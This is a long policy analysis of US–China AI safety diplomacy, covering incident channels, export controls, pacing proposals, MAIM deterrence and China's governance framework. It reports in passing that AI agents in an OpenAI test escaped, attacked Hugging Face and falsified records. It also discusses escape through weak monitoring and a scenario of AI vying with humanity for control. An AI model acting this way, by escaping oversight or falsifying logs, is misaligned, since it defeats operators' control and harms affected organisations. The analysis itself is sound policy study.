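The company first has to notice the break-in, and OpenAI was slow to understand the early signs before the Hugging Face attack. If it does notice, it may not have to tell Washington. Al-Sayed points out that federal oversight relies largely on voluntary cooperation, and that some recent hacking incidents became public only because companies reported themselves. The American government might therefore learn about the break-in from China.

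China has more law on incident reporting. All three of its AI regulations in force in early 2025 required some form of it, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). But if a Chinese AI agent entered an Ohio hospital's computer systems, it might be running on an open-weight model that a stranger had downloaded and altered. In that case the developer would not know about the incident and could not report it, even if the law required major companies to do so.

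The threshold determines whether the warning arrives in time to be useful. Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country, which would mean a notice on the first day. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Under that rule, the notice would go out only after the doctors had lost their records and the hospital already knew something was wrong. With a low threshold, however, a duty officer who receives dozens of trivial notices a week may stop reading them carefully. The governments could set a low threshold for a few sensitive targets, such as hospitals, banks and power grids, and a higher one for everything else.

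Next, the American staff have to establish what the agent did and whether it is still running. They would depend on the company's records, which agents can falsify, as some did in the Hugging Face incident. If the staff wrongly told Beijing that the agent had stopped, Beijing would have less reason to believe their next message.

The call might also go unanswered. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take American calls about a suspected spy balloon, although the two militaries had a crisis line. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, which can take days. A written notice in a fixed format may work better than a phone call, because the receiving officer only has to pass it to superiors.

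Finally, the Americans have to decide how much to reveal. To help the hospital, they would need to identify the flaw in its software, but American hospitals might have the same flaw. A detailed account would also show China how good the agent was at breaking into computers. If they said only that the break-in was an accident, they would be saying what a deliberate attacker would say. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, finds it unclear how either government would convince the other in such a case that the attack was not deliberate.

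Even a bare warning on the first day would give the hospital time to protect its records. That benefit alone justifies the small cost of building the channel, but without a reporting duty in the United States, there would often be nothing to send through it.

### What the United States told the Soviet Union about nuclear locks

Sharing safety knowledge is a bigger step for a government than sending warnings, because the rival keeps what it learns. The usual precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). An unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans, so better Soviet locks made the United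 States safer too.

Writers draw different lessons from the case. Bucknall and colleagues stress that the early locks were simple, so American officials could explain them without giving away anything sensitive about the weapons. RAND stresses that American and Soviet experts already had a history of contact, and argues that the lack of such a history later impeded similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. These explanations are compatible but suggest different policies for AI. If the locks' simplicity was decisive, the United States should look for methods it can explain without revealing how its best models work. If earlier contact was decisive, it should start meeting Chinese experts now, even if it has little to share.

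The locks' benefit is also uncertain. American officials feared that if Pakistan had them, it would feel safe keeping its weapons closer to launch, which could raise the overall risk. Neither RAND nor Bucknall and colleagues give evidence that Soviet engineers used the American designs. The case therefore shows that a country may choose to share a safety device with its main rival, but not that doing so prevented an accident.

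### Which safety research rivals could share

Many AI safety methods make models more useful, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. Both RAND and Bucknall et al. cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people grade the model's answers. Developers use it to make models refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes them better at following instructions. RAND notes that the method can instil Communist Party ideology as easily as liberal values.

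Testing methods can also help developers build more capable models. A test of how well a model can hack gives developers a score to improve, so they could use it to train a model that hacks better. Testers also need ways to draw out a model's full ability. One of these, telling the model to think step by step, improved results on many tasks, and some models now work this way. Even interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Efficiency is particularly valuable to Chinese developers because export controls limit their supply of chips.

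Chinese researchers would probably discover most of these methods themselves. RAND accepts this but argues that a lead of a few months could still matter, especially if progress speeds up.

Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of work by asking whether cooperation in each would advance AI everywhere, help one rival more than the other, expose secrets, or give someone a chance to commit sabotage.

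| Area | Example of joint work | Main worries | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to confirm how much computing a company used to train a model | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's security; a rival could build in a hidden way to cheat | Easier |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Each side may push for standards that favour its own companies | Easier |
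| Infrastructure | A shared computing centre for safety research | Someone could use it to build more capable or harmful systems | Harder |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of a model's dangerous abilities | Testers could reveal secrets, or methods that make a model more capable | Harder |

RAND reaches a similar conclusion. It considers cooperation safer on non-technical matters, including managing risk, defining red lines, reporting incidents and running a safety institute. It adds that the United States could learn from China's experience with reporting rules.

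These judgements are a problem for people who want cooperation without binding limits. Bessent said the two governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models, and the Brookings proposal puts such methods at the centre of the dialogue, but Bucknall and colleagues rate evaluations among the harder areas for cooperation. Officials could reduce the risk by sharing the software that runs tests, or by working on tests for false and biased answers, but tests for cyberattack skills would be much more useful against the dangers that brought the governments together. Verification is one of the easier areas, but it matters most to governments that have made promises and want to check each other's compliance.

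The Institute for Security and Technology's warning scale may be suitable to share because it describes signs that people are losing control of a system without explaining how to build one. Steven Kelly of the institute presented the method behind the scale in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026, during unofficial talks about loss of control. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) report finding a basis for a structured dialogue and argue that common cause on shared risks "is not a concession".

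### Warning of an accident without preventing it

Even if all five steps of the channel had worked perfectly in the Chengdu example, the agent would still have broken into the hospital. If an AI system had escaped permanently, a warning would tell the other government about a disaster it could no longer stop. Al-Sayed supports the idea of a channel but calls it "pointless if not accompanied by state regulation of AI companies". The nuclear centres carry messages about governments' own actions, whereas private companies build frontier AI and may know much more about an accident than their government does.

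This objection is strong against a channel alone, but weaker against shared safety work. A Chinese company that adopted a good American method for monitoring agents might catch an escape before it did harm. A notice about one accident could also let other companies fix the same weakness. But neither measure would stop a company from building a system that existing methods cannot control, which is the case supporters of a binding limit care about most.

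Supporters of talks can reply that governments could not agree on a limit today, and that these measures would prepare them to agree on one later. Al-Sayed thinks that even filling in short, standard messages could force governments to work through technical and organisational questions, which might lead to wider rules. A limit would need an agreed definition of an incident, officials who know their counterparts, and companies that report to their governments, all of which would be useful even if no treaty followed.

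The Cold War offers some support for talks without binding limits. Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Soviet scientists' joint work on ways to verify nuclear tests helped advance arms control. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are weaker evidence, because much of their work is to carry notices that arms control agreements require. R Street likewise says that the Moscow–Washington hotline was valuable for crisis communication, not for producing treaties.

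R Street could not use this reply anyway, because it wants to prevent a gradual movement from talks to limits. MacCarthy and Schonander would accept some movement toward limits, and Al-Sayed would welcome it. They can all support the same incident channel while hoping for different outcomes, which makes a first agreement easier to reach. But this disagreement also gives China's negotiators a reason to ask which outcome the Americans have in mind.

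The reply also depends on having enough time. More than two years passed between the Geneva meeting and the agreement to create a channel. According to VOA, McGuire said at a panel discussion that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. People who expect superintelligence in three years rather than twenty will not think there is time to build habits and definitions first.

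## The case for securing a lead before bargaining

Some people who fear losing control of AI conclude that the United States should get further ahead of China before it accepts any limit. They argue that a country with a long lead can slow down and work on safety without its rival overtaking it, and that it can get better terms because the rival has more to gain from a deal. People often combine these arguments, but the two arguments support different policies on export controls.

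### Slowing down while staying ahead

The best-known version of this view is Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thought that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because models were still too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to help build its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

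Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The proposal does not call for a halt, but Amodei thinks that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

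Amodei also wants the United States to extend its lead over China. He asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. This fits the rest of his plan, because American companies can slow down together only as far as their lead over China allows, a limit he acknowledges, according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026).

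In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He restated the third step as coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

Anthropic would profit from some of this. According to Stan, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that the company competes with Chinese open models. But Amodei's speed limits would also restrict Anthropic, so commercial interest does not explain the whole plan.

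### How much time a lead buys

Suppose American companies are four months ahead of Chinese companies. They could stop for four months, or work at half speed for eight, before the Chinese companies caught up. Either way, the American companies would reach any given level of capability four months later than at full speed. In general, if the lead is *L* months and the leader slows to a fraction *s* of its normal speed, the lead lasts *L* / (1 − *s*) months. The total delay by then is *L* months however much the leader slows, so gaining an extra year or two requires a lead of that length.

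Anthropic hopes for a lead of about that length. The company says the United States and its allies could lock in an advantage of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they enforced export controls properly and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models.

The existing lead appears to be much shorter. In 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private. This is only a rough guide to the gap between the two countries. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot make some of the strongest open-weight models, but American companies also publish open-weight models, and some Chinese models are closed. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind. Comparisons of released models may also miss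 the best systems that American companies keep to themselves.

The lead also depends heavily on computing power. Chhabra (2025) testified to a US Senate committee that China "meaningfully lags only on compute", above all in making AI chips at the necessary scale. The case for export controls is strongest here because they target China's main shortage.

If the lead is four to six months, it would allow at most half of the shorter delay Amodei wants. The full delay would require a longer lead or for China to slow down as well.

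The calculation assumes that Chinese companies would keep progressing at the same speed if American ones slowed down. They might not, because some of their progress may come from distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. This is a competitor's accusation, and it does not show how much the Chinese models gained. But if copying matters as much as Anthropic suggests, slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with less to copy. They could catch up by copying but would have to do their own research to get ahead, so a short lead might last longer than the calculation suggests.

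In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls the belief that China would keep racing if America slowed "complete BS". If he is right, the United States needs less of a lead than Amodei thinks, but it would have to risk its current lead to find out.

### How much safety the time would buy

Nobody has measured how much an extra year of work would reduce the danger. Amodei would use the time for alignment, interpretability, longer testing and more careful operations, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. He argues that researchers can learn far more from existing models than they could from 2023 models. The Hugging Face incident partly supports him, because the agents escaped through poor isolation and incomplete monitoring, which engineers could plausibly fix in a year.

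A year would achieve much less if learning to control AI smarter than people takes decades, as Scher and colleagues think it might. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The strategy depends on that claim, because a leader that cannot solve the problem in the time available only postpones the danger.

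The leader's safety work must also protect people from the follower's AI. Once the lead is gone, Chinese companies will have equally capable systems, and an accident in one of them could harm Americans. Amodei expects other companies to adopt safety methods once someone publishes them, and he expects well-built AI to help defend against carelessly built AI. Both are possible. Publishing the methods is probably more dependable because it makes accidents less likely, but some of the methods would also help the follower catch up.

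### Whether leaders slow down

There is little evidence that a leader would use its lead this way. The training pauses that the Center for American Progress noted at OpenAI and Anthropic show that a leading company can pause training, but they were short and followed accidents. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. This is the company's own account, and giving up part of a lead over other American firms does not put the country's lead at risk.

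The closest national precedent is discouraging. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it used those years to build more. In 1946 it offered to give up its weapons once an international system of control was working. The Soviet Union refused because it wanted the American weapons destroyed first, and it tested its own bomb three years later. The American monopoly was a far greater advantage than a four-month lead, but it produced neither restraint nor an agreement.

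A leader can always find a reason to save its lead for later, when systems will be more dangerous and extra time more valuable. Waiting can be sensible, but when the time comes to slow down, the next system will also offer the most money and military power. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". His answer in November was legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A law would be much better than a promise to slow down someday, because companies would have to comply even when they would rather not. But it would need the support of an administration that regards the lead as the goal in itself.

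### The administration's version

Scott Bessent says the United States cannot pause because China will not. He also said the country could discuss AI safety with China "because we are in the lead", according to the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026). Donald Trump attacked Amodei's call to slow down but shares his wish to keep China from catching up, NDTV reports.

Bessent thinks the American lead makes it safe to talk to China, but he has not suggested using that lead to slow down. The dialogue that followed fits this approach. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) points out that the dialogue would neither restrain innovation in either country nor change the balance of AI power between them. The approach is consistent if the main danger is a Chinese lead. If the danger is that any developer could lose control of its AI, the administration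 would need to say how large a lead is enough and what it would do differently once it had one.

The administration has not pursued the lead single-mindedly either. Trump kept the controls on the most advanced chips but was open to selling China Nvidia's H200, an older but powerful chip. As of mid-September, his officials had also held back from sanctioning Chinese companies over distillation.

### A lead as a bargaining tool

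An opinion article on the conservative site Townhall claims that the Geneva talks of 2024 "produced nothing because there was no leverage", and that there was some in May 2026. The claim about Geneva is doubtful, because the Chinese delegation's complaints about export controls show that the Americans did control something China wanted. The talks may instead have lacked an offer to trade it.

Chris McGuire would combine pressure with negotiation. He led US–China AI policy on Joe Biden's National Security Council and was earlier the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* is subtitled "Targeted Dialogue, Maximum Pressure". He wants an agreement that would place modest constraints on American AI development and larger ones on Chinese development. According to VOA, he told a panel that the United States leads but that China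 is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. A country that expects to catch up in a year has good reason to wait for better terms. If the gap were plainly growing, it would have more to lose by waiting.

Unequal agreements do exist. The Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, on which McGuire was the guest, raised the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a possible model for negotiating AI safety. That treaty recognises five states, including China, as nuclear powers, while the other members promise not to acquire the bomb. Under a similar AI treaty, however, China would be the more restricted party, with a strong AI industry of its own to protect. Most of the countries that gave up the bomb had no comparable nuclear programme, and several had an American promise to defend them.

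In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) expect China to reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They still favour using pressure to get a deal that binds both sides. They think the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development, and to drop that threat in exchange for pacing.

The two reasons for seeking a lead require conflicting policies on export controls. If the controls are meant to gain time, the United States should keep them, as Amodei wants. If they are meant to secure an agreement, it must be willing to relax them, and relaxing them will shrink the lead. American negotiators could avoid part of this problem by threatening new controls and offering not to impose them, leaving the existing ones in place. They would still have to decide which controls they were prepared to give up, and China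 would have to believe them.

### The rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department's latest export rule shows how such pressure works. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips had been able to rent them in foreign data centres. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will give Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power, directly or through an intermediary. That limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Chhabra speaks of advanced AI systems that need hundreds of thousands of chips, so the rule leaves Chinese companies enough computing power abroad for modest projects but not for a frontier model.

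Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. American companies operating in those countries can qualify for an exemption.

Several features of the rule would suit bargaining. Officials will review applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), so they could loosen or tighten the policy without writing a new rule. The Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work, and Bessent's Treasury also leads the AI dialogue with China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect on 19 November, which was the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.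 But neither president connected the rule with AI safety in his public account of the meeting, and pressure does little to bring about a safety agreement unless the other side knows what it could do to end that pressure.

China can apply pressure too. It dominates the supply of rare earths, metals used in missiles and drones. In 2025 it guaranteed deliveries in return for lower American tariffs. Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that Washington "has to tread carefully" because China has such tools, and that American data centres depend on many Chinese components.

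American chips may also be losing value as a bargaining tool. Beijing has avoided buying the H200 in order to develop its own chip industry. Chinese companies still rent American chips abroad, so better access must be worth something to them, but it will be worth less as Chinese chips improve. Anyone who wants to trade export controls for an agreement therefore has a reason to bargain soon rather than wait for a larger lead.

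### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that either power could win a race to superintelligence if the other was determined to stop it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang leads AI development at Meta. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that recalls Cold War mutual assured destruction.

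Suppose one state learns that a rival is close to building superintelligence, and fears that the rival will either use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it. The first state could secretly sabotage the project, then openly attack its computers, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. If both states expect this response, neither has much to gain by trying to build superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks. They want states to manage it so that the threat discourages dangerous projects without starting a war.

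Like the strategy of securing a lead, MAIM relies on power rather than trust. But under MAIM a large lead is dangerous, because the closer a country gets to superintelligence, the more reason its rival has to attack.

The threat works only if each side can see what the other is building, tell a bid for superintelligence from ordinary commercial work, and stop the project. Each side must also believe that the project could succeed. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expects China to follow American progress closely, since American companies probably cannot keep its spies out. But it notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. If these sceptics are wrong, China might know about the decisive project but see no reason to stop it until it was too late.

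*Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts MAIM as an alternative to racing, because it would slow both sides. The paper's main objection is that once companies learn to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. This is a serious criticism, because companies have good reason to improve their security, and Amodei wants stronger protection against the theft of models. Measures that prevent theft would also block the spying and sabotage on which deterrence depends.

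Sabotage can also be hard to tell from an accident. If AI agents damage a company's own computers during a test, its government might suspect a foreign attack and disbelieve any denial. Deterrence also would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI's test was not a bid for superintelligence.

### Whether seeking a lead speeds up the race

Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants, and why anyone should assume that Americans would still control AI that powerful. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may take more risks to prevent it. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating.

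The effect of past restrictions on China is hard to judge. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* concludes that the restrictions failed to slow Chinese science and technology, and reports that some analysts think they sped it up by forcing China to rely on itself. It also says that nobody can know how Chinese industry would have developed without them. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First*, by contrast, argues that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment have slowed China's efforts to catch up in AI, but are "only postponing the inevitable".

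Both could be partly right. A ban can leave Chinese companies short of chips for several years while prompting Beijing to spend heavily on replacements. The controls would then lengthen the American lead for a time but leave China harder to pressure afterwards. A temporary lead is enough for someone who wants time for safety work, as long as the leading country uses it for that, but it is much less useful to someone who wants lasting leverage.

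Supporters of a lead reply that China would race anyway. According to War on the Rocks, China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. The plan shows that American restraint alone would not end China's ambitions, but China might still spend less or take fewer risks if the United States held back.

Trying to stay ahead can also make American warnings less convincing. Stan reports that China's Commerce Ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The United States could reduce this suspicion by saying in advance which safety steps by China would lead it to relax which controls. It would then have to accept a smaller lead if China took those steps.

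## China's position on human control and on American proposals

China's leaders want AI to stay under human control, but they oppose using that goal to hold back Chinese companies. Both positions were already in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China's Foreign Ministry issued in October 2023 (the Chinese text is on Secrss, a cybersecurity news site). The ministry called for more controllable AI and declared that every state has an equal right to develop and use the technology, whatever its size, strength or social system. An agreement like the one Chris McGuire wants, which would put tighter limits on China than on the United States, would violate that principle.

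### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi Jinping set out China's position on 17 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the official English version, *Full text: Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (Xi, 2026), he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI is always under human control". In the next sentence he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and "placing one country's security over that of others". He did not name the United States, but Catherine Thorbecke, in a column for The Korea Times, connects the complaint with American blacklists and export controls.

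Near the end of his speech at the World AI Conference, Xi said that governments should keep refining measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum: Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, calls this his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. At a Politburo study session in January, he had warned about future technologies in general. Arcesati adds that "controllable" is a stock term in Chinese AI policy, where it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi did not define these terms, so it is hard to tell whether he meant an AI system pursuing its own aims.

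The Foreign Ministry published a summary of the speech the same day, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). It includes the remarks on human control and national security but leaves out the phrase about loss of control. The summary is much shorter than the speech, so the omission may mean nothing.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees more significance in where Xi placed the subject. She writes in the same forum that Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety for the end of a speech or mention it briefly with other topics. This time it was the second of Xi's four main points, and he had also discussed it at a national science conference a few days earlier.

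### What the official framework requires

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, goes into much more detail. Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator, released it after working with leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) explains that the framework is guidance, not binding law.

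The framework describes a scenario in which an AI copies itself and becomes self-aware. It states that nobody can rule out such a system "vying with humanity for control" (quoted in Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). Its practical advice is more modest. Developers should build in human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision, and consider circuit breakers or "one-click control" for extreme situations.

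A circuit breaker works only on a system that its operator can reach, so a company can shut down a model on its own servers but not the copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded. The drafters did recognise that a defect in an open model can spread to every product built on it, and that criminals can train malicious versions. They propose better assessment of how flaws spread, a remedy that Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. China publishes many of the strongest open-weight models, so this is a serious gap in its main text on keeping control of AI.

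The framework may still lead to binding rules. The standards committee that published the first version in 2024 drafted a plan four months later for the technical standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. But labelling also serves the Communist Party's older interest in controlling information. Sheehan and Singer note that concern about politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far, and they expect it to remain so. Loss of control is one of nearly thirty risks in the framework, and they consider it unclear how the Party ranks them.

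### Graded levels instead of one red line

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank in Beijing, has proposed graded levels of risk instead of a single red line. He also wants China and the United States to share a vocabulary.

A single red line suits a danger that is either present or absent, but the Hugging Face break-in was neither harmless nor catastrophic. Two governments with only one line would have argued about whether the incident crossed it. With several levels of severity, they could require a small step, such as sending a notice, at a low level and a larger one, such as halting a project, at a high level.

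Framework 2.0 already grades risks for domestic use. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on what the system is for, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. Ten days after the framework came out, the standards committee invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for this grading.

The Chinese levels measure how risky a system is before anything has gone wrong, whereas the Institute for Security and Technology's warning scale measures how far people have already lost control of it. On the Chinese scale, an unreleased model in a company's internal test would score high on intelligence but low on how widely people use it, so it might receive only a middling grade, although the Hugging Face attack came from such a test. With two different scales, American and Chinese officials could both speak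 of a "level three" risk and mean different things, which is a good reason to want a shared vocabulary. Tsinghua CISS reports that experts from the two countries have already discussed terminology and loss of control in unofficial meetings.

Grading also gives an accused government more room to argue, because it can admit that an incident happened but insist that it belonged one level lower. This matters little if the higher level requires only a fuller report, but a great deal if it requires a company to stop training. Graded levels therefore work better for an incident channel than for a ban on superintelligence.

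### The state security minister's article

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article on AI in the Cyberspace Administration's magazine on 13 September 2026, eleven days before Xi arrived in Washington. The Los Angeles Times read it as a warning about runaway AI. An American official told the newspaper that the article accurately reflected private thinking inside Xi's government.

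Two other summaries of the article describe different threats and do not mention an AI system escaping from its operators. According to The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, Chen feared that hostile forces would threaten China's "political security" by using deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up divisions. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) adds cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, data collection by foreign spies, and Chinese users who enter sensitive information into foreign AI products.

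The article therefore seems to be mainly about misuse. This matters for negotiation because a government that fears foreign hackers and propaganda has a reason to want better AI of its own, while one that fears runaway AI has a reason to want slower development everywhere. Chen called for more research into computing chips and software, a platform to monitor AI risks, and specific laws on AI research and development. In Cowhig's (2026) translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen treats AI as a strategic industry, with innovation as the driving force and security as the "baseline requirement".

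Chen also counted foreign restrictions on technology among the problems facing China. He didn't mention the calls by Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down. But Dario Amodei's essay had appeared only the day before, so Chen may have finished writing before he could read it.

### "Fearmongering" and the two conditions

That month, shortly after an AI researcher's warning set off a public argument in the United States about AI safety, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", the Los Angeles Times reported. The ministry added that the American approach would only disrupt global AI governance.

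The ministry was more likely objecting to the remedies Americans were proposing, such as Amodei's plan, which included tighter chip controls on China, than dismissing the danger as imaginary. Dismissing it would have contradicted the government's own framework, which describes a scenario as frightening as most American ones.

A post by the state broadcaster CCTV around the start of September was more constructive. It set two conditions for discussing AI with the United States:

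1. The two sides must separate genuine security threats from mere technological competition.
2. The United States must first prove that any rules apply equally to its own companies.

According to the Center for American Progress, observers widely took these as China's terms for the September talks. However, a broadcaster's post commits the government to less than a ministry statement would.

Some cases are easy to sort under the first condition. A model that helps terrorists make a virus is a security threat, and a cheap Chinese model that wins customers from an American one is competition. Frontier development is both, because a training run that might produce an uncontrollable system might also produce the best product on the market, and a company that delays the run loses money whatever its reason. Advanced chips also fall into both categories, since the United States restricts them as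 a security matter and China sees the restrictions as containment. The first condition could help the governments agree on a short list of dangerous abilities, but it would be of little use in negotiating how fast the whole frontier should advance.

On the second condition, CCTV asked why the United States should not investigate its own companies before asking China to restrict models or disclose risks. It singled out Anthropic and called for public rules and third-party audits. The Center for American Progress replies that the United States has mostly met this condition. The government held back two Anthropic models, got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6, and exempted Chinese open-weight models from its review framework. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January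 2028.

That reply is convincing about the restrictions but not about openness. The federal framework was secret, so a Chinese official could fairly say that nobody outside the government could check how strictly it applied. One American idea for the talks also fit the condition poorly. According to a Reuters report quoted by the Center for American Progress, the United States had suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks, whereas CCTV had asked for investigations and outside audits.

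### The interests behind the position

The Party wants to protect its rule from runaway AI, but it has the same reason to worry about AI that lets ordinary people organise or publish freely. Its interest in control is therefore much broader than the concern about runaway AI that it shares with American safety researchers.

China also wants to catch up, and American-led restrictions have spurred it to develop its own technology, as Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) notes. The government's "AI Plus" programme aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. This focus on everyday use lets Chinese diplomats argue that American companies are responsible for the most dangerous advances. American officials answer that entities linked to China have tried to steal or copy the best American models, which suggests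 that China wants similar capabilities.

A limit could suit a country that is behind, depending on where the governments set it. China would gain if American companies had to wait at their present level while Chinese companies caught up. If both had to stop where they were, China would be agreeing to stay behind.

Specialists disagree about how China's place in the AI race affects its willingness to talk. Lu argued in July that Chinese leaders became more interested in safety as their companies approached the frontier, because a country that wants to lead must engage with others' concerns. In September, Kyle Chan of Brookings told the Los Angeles Times that China seemed more willing to discuss an agreement as it appeared to fall behind. Both could be right if China was motivated by prestige in July and by fear of American accidents in September. But outsiders cannot safely use China's position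 in the race to predict what it would sign.

Open-weight models help China win users abroad. The German broadcaster DW reports that Chinese models attract them with lower costs. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, argues in DigiChina that the models' popularity gives China a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology, especially since there are few cheap American alternatives. Xi praised "open source" in his first main point, before turning to safety. Schaefer also sees two pressures against open release. Larger models cost more to train, so companies need to charge for them, and more powerful models are riskier to release.

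Finally, China wants to help write the world's AI rules. In Shanghai, where the World AI Cooperation Organization had just been founded, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years and offered 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system. Most countries have no frontier AI company, so these offers may matter more to them than a US-China agreement would. The offers also give China a reason to prefer rules made through the United Nations or its own organisation, where it can expect more support than in a meeting with American officials alone.

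### What Chinese developers do

Concordia AI, a research group, found that five of ten leading developers had reported safety evaluations. This offers limited reassurance, because the group counted any developer that had reported results with at least one release over the past year. A company that published results for one model and none for its next four would still count. So would a company whose model failed the test, or whose test had nothing to do with loss of control.

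The 60 per cent rise in monthly papers on frontier safety shows growing interest among researchers, but companies do not have to use what researchers publish. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China was behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks, though they thought the Party was investing heavily in catching up.

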